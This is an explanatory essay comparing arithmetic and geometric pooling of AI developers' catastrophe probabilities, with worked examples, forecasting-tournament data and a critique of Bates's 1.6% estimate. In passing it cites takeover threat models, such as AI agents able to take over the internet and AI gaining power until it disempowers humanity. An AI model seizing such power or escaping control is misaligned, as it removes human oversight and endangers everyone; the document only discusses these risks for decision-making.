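# Arithmetic and geometric pooling of AI developers' catastrophe estimates

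## What would AI developers be pooling, and why?

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities for one event, such as three forecasters' chances of rain, into a single probability. The two common rules are the arithmetic pool, which is the average of the probabilities, and the geometric pool, which takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts it back to a probability. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two rules usually give answers within a few percentage points of each other. They diverge when some of the probabilities are very small and the forecasters disagree by a large factor, as is often the case with forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

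Suppose two companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable ones) must decide together whether to release a new model. One puts the chance that the release ends in catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other puts it at 10%. They have agreed on a go or no-go threshold, a probability of catastrophe above which they will not release the model, and they need one number to compare with it. The arithmetic pool is about 5% and the geometric pool is about 1%.

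### Odds, log odds and averages

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, and a probability of 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1+o).

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they are useful because independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, from 1 to 999 up to 10 to 999, which is a probability of about 1%. The log odds rise from −6.91 to −4.60, a step of 2.30. A second such result adds another 2.30 and brings the probability to about 9%. The gap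 between the two companies therefore equals slightly more than two such results. The addition works only if the tests are independent. Neyman points out that if the tests tend to err together, treating them as separate evidence moves the probability too far.

For n developers with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and odds o₁ to oₙ, the two rules are:

- Arithmetic pool: P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- Geometric pool: O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then P = O / (1 + O)

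Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the log odds. The two companies' log odds, −6.91 and −2.20, average to −4.55, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%. The arithmetic pool is (0.1% + 10%)/2, or 5.05%. In the technical literature, the arithmetic pool is called the linear pool and the geometric pool is called the logarithmic pool.

A third candidate is the median, the middle estimate when they are sorted by size. With two estimates, the median is their midpoint, so here it equals the arithmetic pool. The two can differ when a third company joins. If that company estimated 2%, the median would be 2%, the arithmetic pool 4.0% and the geometric pool 1.3%.

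Comparing the two rules requires a way to score forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time, so that one in ten of her 10% events occurs. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, but the log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. If the catastrophe happened, the company that estimated 10% and the company that estimated 0.1% would have similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.998, but log scores of 2.3 and 6.9.

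### Why independent companies might pool

The main argument for pooling is that any company can release a model without its rivals' permission. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take some step alone. Each member wants to take it only if it benefits everyone, and each estimates the benefit with an unbiased random error. The step goes ahead as soon as one member thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the step is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single member would then wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. In the case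 of the two companies, the one that estimates 0.1% releases the model, and the other's estimate of 10% does not prevent it.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If every company held one, the most pessimistic company would decide for all, and the group would reject too many steps worth taking. A pooled estimate is a way to avoid both extremes.

Pooling is one of several ways for a group to deal with differing estimates. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the members first share their data and reasoning, though they expect that members will quite often still disagree. An agent that cannot consult the others can require a higher estimate before acting, because its decision matters only when everyone else has decided against acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting alone rises from 0 to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. The group can also hold a majority vote,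 which in effect uses the median estimate. With five agents, voting came close to the results of a decision-maker who knew the true value. However, a vote counts a company whose estimate is just over the threshold the same as one whose estimate is a hundred times over it, while a pooled probability keeps some of that information.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the historical objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom a vote of their peers would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer is that earlier societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. They also note that the problem is worse for steps that nobody can undo. That point seems more relevant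 to AI, because a good record over many recoverable gambles is weak evidence about an unrecoverable one.

Scientists have given up unilateral action before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. AI developers are a harder case because the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at the AI developer Anthropic, says that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Pooling can correct an overly optimistic estimate, but it doesn't stop a company that shares the group's estimate and wants to release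 anyway.

### What developers' leaders have said

Real estimates are much less tidy than 0.1% and 10%. The newest come from September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces his post and the replies of two senior colleagues. The figure people most often quote from a chief executive is a year older. On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports his answer, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) contains a more specific warning. The table adds the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*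 (Chivers, 2026), and two founders of AI companies, whose views appear second-hand in a survey of p(doom) figures, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none | VandeHei and Allen |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic, September 2026 | "could happen" | extinction or similarly bad outcomes | next few years | none | VandeHei and Allen |
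| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, September 2026 | "could" | a swarm of AI agents is able to take over the internet | 6–12 months | misalignment stays at a similar level | Amodei |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | very near term | none | Chivers |
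| Elon Musk, xAI, no date | about 20% | "doom" | none | none | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs, no date | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom" | none | none | Scribner |

Only three of the seven rows contain a percentage, and one of those is a lower bound. Hubinger's is the most usable because he specifies both an event and a period. For a joint decision, however, a catastrophe estimate is a developer's stated probability that a particular step or period leads to a particular disaster. Neither Hubinger's statement nor Marks's qualifies, because Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thinks so and Marks posted in a personal capacity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which conveys alarm but gives no probability to average.

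Amodei's 25% is also vaguer than it looks. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) reports that he gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". Taken literally, this leaves no chance of a middling future. Either "badly" includes many outcomes short of extinction or he was speaking loosely, and both are plausible for an answer given on a conference stage.

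### The estimates have to concern the same event

Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of the chance of extinction, while Amodei's 25% is an estimate of the chance that things go really badly. Their arithmetic pool is 17.5%, but that figure is not the probability of any clearly defined event. Extinction is one way things could go really badly, so one person could hold both estimates without contradiction, and there may be no disagreement for a pooling rule to settle. The word "doom" is ambiguous in the same way. As Scribner notes, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Careful wording does not fully prevent the problem. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question asked specifically about losing control of AI.

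Differences in period can distort a pooled estimate more than differences in wording. Suppose the industry makes ten comparable releases a year for ten years, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe over the decade is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. So a company that estimates 0.1% for the next release and a company that estimates 10% for the next ten years may hold almost the same view. If they pool the two numbers without converting them to the same period, the geometric mean is 1% and the arithmetic mean is about 5%. As estimates for a single release, these are about ten and fifty times what either company believes.

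Catastrophe estimates also depend on what developers are assumed to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that AI development is not a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold it back. This can be a reason to distrust any single number, but it is mainly a reason to state which choices the number assumes. Suppose a developer sees a 2% risk in releasing a model as it is and a 0.1% risk in releasing it with stronger safeguards, and thinks it equally likely to do either. Its overall estimate is 1.05%, but a meeting deciding whether to release the model, and with which safeguards, would need the two separate figures.

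The conditions should also cover rivals' behavior. One company may be estimating the chance that its own model causes a catastrophe, while another estimates the chance that some model does so in the months after the release. The second estimate includes danger that would exist even without the release. Two companies could sensibly pool their answers to a question such as "What is the probability that releasing this model next month, with the safeguards in its current safety plan, causes an event within two years that kills at least a million people?" The details could well differ, as long as every company answers the same question.

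Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, put the risk at 10–20% in August 2026, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presents the same range as his estimate of human extinction in particular. He may well be right that these estimates are guesses. But a company that releases a model has acted as if the risk were low enough, whether or not it wrote a number down, and writing the guess down at least lets its partners question it.

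Developers show little public sign of exchanging numerical estimates before a release. In the autumn of 2026, their leaders called for other kinds of coordination. Altman said that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), and that development should be slower than it could be. Amodei asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. His November outline for legislation begins with risk assessment requirements.

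Such assessments would be natural inputs to a pool, but only where they state a probability for a defined event. A grade in words must first be converted to a number, and the choice of number can affect the result more than the choice of pooling rule. Christiano's "meaningful risk" might mean 1% or 20%. Pooled geometrically with an estimate of 0.1%, 1% gives about 0.3% and 20% gives about 1.6%.

Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who have much the same access as employees. Amodei wants every frontier company to accept them, mainly so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how well its models are aligned. Evaluators embedded in several companies could also ask them all the same question, about the same event, over the same period and with the same safeguards.

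## How does each rule treat estimates of 0.1% and 10%?

Pooling the two companies' estimates of 0.1% and 10% gives 5.05% arithmetically and 1.04% geometrically. The arithmetic pool is 4.95 percentage points from each estimate. The geometric pool is halfway between them in ratio, since its odds are about 10.5 times the optimistic company's odds, and the pessimistic company's odds are about 10.5 times the pool's. Each pool is much closer to one estimate when measured on the other pool's scale. The arithmetic pool is about half the higher estimate but about 50 times the lower one, while the geometric pool is less than one percentage point above the lower estimate and almost nine below the higher one.

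### Changing one estimate at a time

| Estimates | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 0.01% and 10% | 5.005% | 0.33% |
| 0.2% and 10% | 5.10% | 1.47% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10.05% | 1.56% |

When the optimist lowers its estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic pool hardly moves. The optimist contributes only 0.05 of the pool's 5.05 percentage points, so it can't lower the pool by more than that, however safe it thinks the model is. The geometric pool drops by about two-thirds, because cutting one of two estimates tenfold divides the pooled odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

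When the pessimist doubles its estimate from 10% to 20%, the arithmetic pool almost doubles too. The pessimist's odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the geometric pool's odds rise by a factor of 1.5, the square root of 2.25.

If either company adds 0.1 percentage points to its estimate, the arithmetic pool rises by 0.05 points. The geometric pool rises by 0.43 points if the optimist makes the change (from 0.1% to 0.2%) and by less than 0.01 points if the pessimist does (from 10% to 10.1%). The geometric pool is therefore much more sensitive than the arithmetic pool to whether the optimist's figure should have been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500.

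### Five developers

With more than two developers, the median becomes a separate pooling rule. For five estimates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, the arithmetic pool is 2.88%. The highest estimate contributes 2 of those 2.88 percentage points, or 69%, and the three lowest together contribute about 10% of the pool. The geometric pool is 1.00%, because the estimates are spaced almost evenly in ratio on either side of 1%, which is also the median.

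| Change to the group | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88% | 1.00% | 1% |
| Highest estimate rises to 20% | 4.88% | 1.17% | 1% |
| Lowest estimate falls to 0.01% | 2.86% | 0.63% | 1% |
| Highest developer leaves | 1.10% | 0.55% | 0.65% |
| Lowest developer leaves | 3.58% | 1.77% | 2% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer estimates are, but it always equals the middle developer's estimate. If that estimate rose from 1% to 2%, the median would double, while the arithmetic pool would rise only to 3.08% and the geometric pool to 1.15%.

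The last two rows of the table show that changing the group's membership has a large effect under every rule. If the most worried developer leaves, the arithmetic pool falls by more than half and the geometric pool by nearly half. Membership is therefore probably a more important decision than the formula, and a group can make that decision unintentionally by letting its most cautious member drop out.

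### Why the arithmetic pool is higher

The arithmetic pool can never fall below the highest estimate divided by the number of developers, because the sum of the estimates is at least as large as the highest one. One estimate of 10% therefore guarantees a pool of at least 5% in a group of two, 2% in a group of five and 0.5% in a group of twenty. The geometric pool has no such lower limit, so one developer can bring it as close to zero as it likes by lowering its own estimate, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the pool zero.

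The geometric pool comes out lower for small risks in general because probability is an S-shaped function of the log odds ℓ, p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). Below 50% the curve bends upward, so each equal step in log odds adds more probability than the last. In the two-company case, the first half of the increase from −6.91 to −2.20 raises the probability by 0.94 percentage points and the second half raises it by 8.96.

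If every estimate is below 50%, the geometric pool is never above the arithmetic pool, and the two are equal only when all the developers agree. The proof uses the curve f that converts log odds ℓ into a probability p. Its second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below 50%, so the curve bends upward there. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about such curves, implies that the average of f(ℓ₁), …, f(ℓₙ) is at least as large as f at the average of ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. The first quantity is the arithmetic pool, because it averages the probabilities themselves. The second is the geometric pool, because it averages the log odds and then converts the result back into a probability.

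If all the estimates are above 50%, the geometric pool is higher than the arithmetic pool. With estimates on both sides of 50%, the result depends on the numbers. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) use the pair 30% and 80%, which gives an arithmetic pool of 55% and a geometric pool of 57%. They also prove that, for two estimates, each pool is above 50% exactly when the estimates add up to more than 100%. With three estimates, the pools can fall on opposite sides of 50%. If two developers say 10% and a third says 99.99%, the arithmetic pool is 40% and the geometric pool is 83%. Geometric pooling gives extra influence to whoever is closest to certainty, whether of safety or of catastrophe, so it is not inherently optimistic. For a risk that most people put below 10%, however, the person with that extra influence is usually the one who is nearly certain of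 safety.

### How large the gap is

For two developers with small estimates, the gap depends only on the factor r by which they differ. If the lower estimate is a, the arithmetic pool is a(1 + r)/2 and the geometric pool is close to a√r, so the arithmetic pool is larger by a factor of

(1 + r) / (2√r).

For small probabilities, the arithmetic pool is 1.06 times the geometric pool when one estimate is twice the other, 1.7 times when it is ten times the other, 5.05 times when it is a hundred times the other, and almost 16 times when it is a thousand times the other. Ordinary disagreement therefore makes little difference to which rule is used. For 0.1% and 10%, the exact ratio is 4.8 rather than 5.05, because 10% is slightly too large to treat probability and odds as equal.

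For a large group there is a similar formula. Assume that the developers' log odds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. When probabilities are small they nearly equal the odds, so the geometric pool is about e^m. The mean of a quantity whose logarithm is normal is e^(m + s²/2). Dividing one by the other leaves

arithmetic pool / geometric pool ≈ exp(s²/2).

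The ratio depends on the square of the spread s and not on the centre m. It is 1.3 if s corresponds to a factor of two, and 1.8 for a factor of three. If s corresponds to a factor of ten (s = 2.30), about two-thirds of the developers' estimates are within a factor of ten of the centre, and the ratio is 14.

The ratio of 14 is too high because the formula allows estimates above 100%. For a group centred on 0.01% with a tenfold spread, the true ratio is about 13. For a group with the same spread centred on 1%, the range in which many published estimates of AI risk fall, the arithmetic pool is about 5.8%, so the ratio is about 6. The ratio also tends to be lower in small groups, since much of the arithmetic average comes from rare high estimates that a group of five may not contain.

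In this model the geometric pool equals the median, because a normal distribution is symmetric. They differ when the log odds have a longer tail on one side. If the lowest of the five developers' estimates were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric pool would fall from 1.00% to 0.25%, while the median would stay at 1% and the arithmetic pool at about 2.9%.

### Extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament

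Real forecasts have this kind of tail. The largest collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists in various threats and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, explained their probabilities and tried to persuade one another. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's estimates much. This suggests that AI developers may not be able to agree on a single number through discussion, which is a reason to want a pooling rule.

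The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median expert's estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster's at 1%. Pooling these two medians gives 3.5% arithmetically and 2.5% geometrically. That difference is fairly small, but the individual forecasts are much further apart than the medians.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted each participant's forecast for 2023 to 2100 into a constant annual risk and compared several ways of combining the results. He left out forecasts of exactly zero, including 7 of the 163 AI forecasts.

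| Cause of extinction | Arithmetic mean, per year | Median, per year | Geometric pool, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 |
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.00548% | 22 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0208% | 0.00128% | 0.000937% | 22 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.00840% | 0.0000641% | 0.0000469% | 179 |

For AI, the lowest nonzero forecast was about 1 in 8 trillion per year and the highest was 3.19%. The 95th-percentile forecast was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile forecast. If the log odds were normally distributed with that much spread, the formula would predict the two pools to differ by a factor of well over 1,000, but they differ by a factor of 22.

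This is because the estimates below the median are spread much more widely than those above it. The 95th percentile is 46 times the median, which is what a normal distribution with a tenfold spread would produce. The median is about 10,700 times the 5th percentile, which implies a spread of nearly three hundredfold. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the upper half and is about nine times the median, not far from what a tenfold spread would suggest. The geometric pool is less than half the median because the long lower tail lowers it.

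One forecaster can have a surprisingly large effect on a pooled estimate, even in a group of 156. If everyone else had forecast 0%, the highest forecast alone would make the arithmetic mean 0.020%, which is more than both the median and the geometric pool of the actual forecasts. Removing that forecaster would lower the arithmetic mean by about 17% and the geometric pool by only 4%. Removing someone who gave the lowest forecast would leave the arithmetic mean practically unchanged and raise the geometric pool by about 14%. Neither rule is robust in the way the median is, but they are sensitive to different forecasters.

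The rule also affects how AI compares with other dangers. The annual risk from AI is 73% of the risk from all causes under the arithmetic mean, but 40% under the geometric pool, as Grilo points out. Someone dividing a budget among these risks would therefore do it rather differently depending on the rule.

Grilo concludes that the choice of forecaster matters far more than the choice of pooling method, since optimists' and pessimists' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, while the methods' results for AI differ by a factor of at most 22. This is true for a person who can choose whom to believe, but a group of developers that has promised to count every member's estimate can't choose, and a factor of 22 is still a large difference for them.

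A smaller set of estimates shows a similar gap. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected estimates for other threats that people have plausibly claimed could wipe out humanity, such as bioterror, asteroids and supernovae, as a benchmark for the risk from advanced AI. The estimates had a weighted arithmetic mean of 0.00539%, about fifteen times their weighted geometric mean of 0.000365%.

### The period and the format of the question

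Grilo's use of annual risks is convenient, but it affects the results. An average annual risk of 0.120% implies a chance of about 9% by 2100. The average of the participants' own forecasts for 2100 must be lower than that, because the total risk over 78 years cannot exceed 100%, however high the annual risk. The highest AI forecast, 3.19% a year, amounts to 92% by 2100.

The two companies can run into the same problem if their 0.1% and 10% are annual risks that stay constant for ten years. Averaging the estimates and then converting gives a ten-year risk of 40%, while converting first gives 33%. The order also matters for geometric pooling, which gives 10% and 12% respectively. Developers should therefore convert their estimates to the period that the decision concerns, not just any common period, before they pool them.

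The answer format may be a bigger worry. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, and giving examples of very unlikely events, lowered the typical answer by a factor of about a million. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much weaker effect could still be enormous.

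If such an effect reached only some of the developers, it would lower the geometric pool more than the arithmetic pool. For example, if two companies would both say 1% when asked for a percentage, but one is asked for odds and says 1 in 100 million, the arithmetic pool falls from 1% to 0.5% and the geometric pool falls to 0.001%. The simple remedy is to ask everyone in the same format, though that leaves open which format reveals what people really believe.

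### The 1.6% in "Dissolving" AI Risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) gives a well-known headline estimate of a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from an AI that escapes human control. The estimate is low largely because it relies on a geometric mean. Bates, a health economist who posted the essay under the name Froolow, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund. That grant-maker's own central estimate was 15%, and it had named 3% as low enough to change its direction. The essay later won a third prize in a different contest. According to Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

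Bates started from a model by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps in sequence. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was, given the ones before it. The typical answers were 97.2% that there will be strong incentives to build advanced AI systems, 72.8% that safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, 62.5% that nobody will deliberately set them a catastrophic task, 85.1% that they will gain the power to do a lot of damage, 57.0% that this power will grow until they disempower humanity, and 87.2% that this would be an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

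He then made 5,000 "synthetic" forecasts. For each one, the simulation picked a random respondent's answer to the first step, another random answer to the second and so on, then multiplied the six. A single low answer makes the product small. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%, but replacing two of them with 10% and 100% lowers the product to 1.3%. About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and roughly 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%.

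The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is far higher. The essay puts it at "perhaps around 15%", and a commenter on the forum where Bates posted the essay gave 9.65%. Both are well above the Future Fund's 3%, whereas the headline figure is below it.

The headline figure is low only because the geometric mean gives low forecasts so much influence. The essay attributes it to the way uncertainty compounds over six steps, which does produce many low forecasts and a few very high ones. But when the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, so mixing the answers at random does not change the arithmetic mean.

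By the same reasoning, if the six survey figures were plain averages, the arithmetic mean should have been close to 18.7%. Another commenter suggested that it wasn't because the figures were geometric means of odds. The geometric pool tends to be higher than the average for steps that most people put above 50%. If the commenter is right, geometric pooling raised the estimate when Bates applied it to each step and lowered it when he applied it to the products.

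The simulation's random mixing ignores the fact that people who think one step is unlikely may well think the same of the next. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* itself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". One critic in the comments thought this was the essay's main fault, and that Bates should have taken each respondent's overall probability and pooled those, with the geometric mean of the odds if he liked. That seems right for a group of developers too, because each has its own view of how the steps are related, and pooling their final estimates preserves it.

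### The coin objection

The best-known objection in the comments is that the geometric means for all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. In the example given, a fair coin decides which of two biased coins is flipped next, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the two possible results would have a combined probability of about 20%.

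This is a decisive argument against taking the geometric mean of raw probabilities, but not against taking the geometric mean of odds, which Bates said he had used. The odds of heads are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, which multiply to 1, and odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. The geometric pool avoids the inconsistency because it divides the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event happens by the sum of that mean and the corresponding mean for the event not happening. For the two companies, the raw geometric means are 1.00% for a catastrophe and 94.8% for no catastrophe, which add up to 95.8%. Dividing 1.00 by 95.8 gives 1.04%, as before. With risks this small, the correction makes almost no practical difference.

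However, the objection still holds with other numbers. The odds version gets the first example right only because 99% and 1% are equally far from 50%. The same commenter later proposed a bet that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The true chance is 25%, but the geometric pool is 9%. If we instead flipped one of two coins at random, and they landed heads 0.1% and 10% of the time, the true chance of heads would be 5.05% and the geometric pool would be 1.04%.

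Bates accepted that the arithmetic mean was right for the coins, but kept a weak preference for the geometric mean as a summary of people's forecasts, and insisted that the whole distribution mattered more than either. The objector thought geometric pooling reasonable for combining experts' forecasts, but wanted the arithmetic mean for turning one's own remaining uncertainty into a bet. Their views were therefore closer than their headline figures, which differed sixfold. They disagreed about whether a set of survey answers is more like a set of coins, of which chance has picked one, or more like several readings of the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that arithmetic averaging is correct in the first case, and that geometric pooling is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence.

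## What has to be true for each rule to be correct?

We can partly determine mathematically whether a set of estimates is more like a set of coins or more like several readings of the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues built artificial worlds, each a complete probability model of two reports and the event they concern. For each world, they derived the true probability of the event given both reports. A pooling rule is exact in a world if it gives that probability. In some worlds, neither arithmetic nor geometric pooling is exact, and the right answer comes from multiplying the odds, which can give a figure outside the range of the two estimates.

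### One estimate is right and nobody knows which

Averaging is exact when each report describes a different case and only one case applies, as with a coin picked at random from two. For developers, this is the mixture reading, which assumes that exactly one estimate is right and nobody knows which. Suppose the safeguards either work as the first company believes, giving the release a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, or fail in the way the second company fears, giving it a 10% chance. If both theories are equally likely, the overall risk is 5.05%.

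Equal weights are correct under the mixture reading only if the two theories are equally likely to be right. If the group thinks the optimistic theory has a 90% chance of being right, the risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%. The geometric pool of 1.04% corresponds to a 9.5% chance that the pessimistic theory is right. So a group that accepts the mixture reading but pools geometrically is treating the optimistic theory as more than nine times as likely as the pessimistic one, probably without meaning to.

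Averaging is also nearly right in a case that involves no mixture. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who separately toss the same coin many times and then each state the probability that the next toss lands heads. If their samples are large and equal in size, each probability is close to the frequency that person saw, and the average is close to the frequency in the combined sample. If one company saw 1 failure in 1,000 trials of a safeguard and another saw 100 in 1,000, the combined record would be 101 failures in 2,000 trials, or 5.05%, which is the average of 0.1% and 10%. However, results that far apart would suggest that the companies had tested different things, and nobody has a sample of catastrophes to count.

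### Independent evidence and a common prior

Now suppose that the companies started from the same prior, the probability they gave to a catastrophe before they examined the model, and that each then gathered its own evidence. Suppose also that the evidence is independent in the sense that, for someone who already knew whether the release would end in catastrophe, one company's findings would say nothing about the other's. Each company's odds then equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of its evidence. Multiplying the two companies' odds counts both pieces of evidence, as it should, but it counts the prior twice. The correct formula divides the prior out once:

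combined odds = o₁ × o₂ / prior odds

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) give an example in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*. Two experts start from a probability of 80%, or odds of 4, and each finds evidence that doubles the odds to 8. The correct odds are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, a probability of 94.1%. Multiplying the two reports gives odds of 64, or 98.5%, because this counts the starting odds twice.

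For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the product of the odds is 1 to 8,991, and the answer depends on the prior.

| Common prior | Optimist's evidence | Pessimist's evidence | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | divided the odds by 999 | divided the odds by 9 | 0.011% |
| 10% | divided the odds by 111 | changed nothing | 0.1% |
| 1% | divided the odds by 10 | multiplied the odds by 11 | 1.1% |
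| 0.1% | changed nothing | multiplied the odds by 111 | 10% |
| 0.01% | multiplied the odds by 10 | multiplied the odds by 1,111 | 53% |

The same two estimates can therefore justify any probability from about 1 in 9,000 to more than 1 in 2, so no formula that uses only those estimates can be correct in every row. The geometric pool is correct if the prior equals the pool itself, 1.04%, and the arithmetic pool is correct if the prior is 0.21%.

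Even when both companies give the same estimate, the correct combined figure can be different. If both say 2% and the prior was 1%, each has found evidence of danger, and the correct figure is about 4%. If the prior was 4%, each has found evidence of safety, and the correct figure is about 1%. Any average gives 2% in both cases. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* has a similar example, in which doctors with different information all say 90% and the right answer is somewhat higher. Its main result is that averages of any kind are "almost never" efficient when the forecasts draw on different information.

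The prior also determines which estimate is surprising. Advocates of the geometric pool often argue that nobody would give a very low probability without strong evidence, so a pool should respond to such estimates. Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample with 20 coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The expert who says 10% must know something. Likewise, if the prior for a catastrophe was 0.1%, the company that still says 0.1% has learned nothing, and the one that says 10% has all the evidence.

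Developers have no agreed prior for AI catastrophe because there is no record of past cases to base one on. The nearest substitute is probably the estimate each company would have given before it tested the new model. If those estimates differ as much as the ones given after testing, the companies' disagreement has little to do with the tests.

### Where the geometric pool is exact

Tammet and colleagues find three situations in which geometric pooling is exact, and none of them fits the two companies well.

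If both reports repeat the same evidence, multiplying the odds counts that evidence twice, while averaging the log odds counts it once. But two companies that started from the same prior and read the same evidence correctly would report the same number, and both the arithmetic and geometric pools would return it. Shared evidence is therefore a reason not to multiply, but it gives no reason to prefer one average to the other. The companies could report 0.1% and 10% in this case only if at least one of them had misread the evidence.

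In another case, both sources are overconfident by the same amount. Each has independent evidence but reports twice the log odds that its evidence justifies, so a source whose evidence supports odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. Averaging the log odds of two such reports halves each one, which corrects the overconfidence, and adds the results, which combines the independent evidence. For the two companies, the justified estimates would be 3.1% and 25%, which combine to 1.04%, the same as the geometric pool.

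That calculation starts from a prior of 50%, as the simulated world does. Few people would use that prior for a catastrophe, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the prior were 1%, justified estimates of 3.1% and 25% would both be evidence of danger, and together they would imply a risk of 51%. Overconfidence alone is therefore not enough to make the geometric pool correct.

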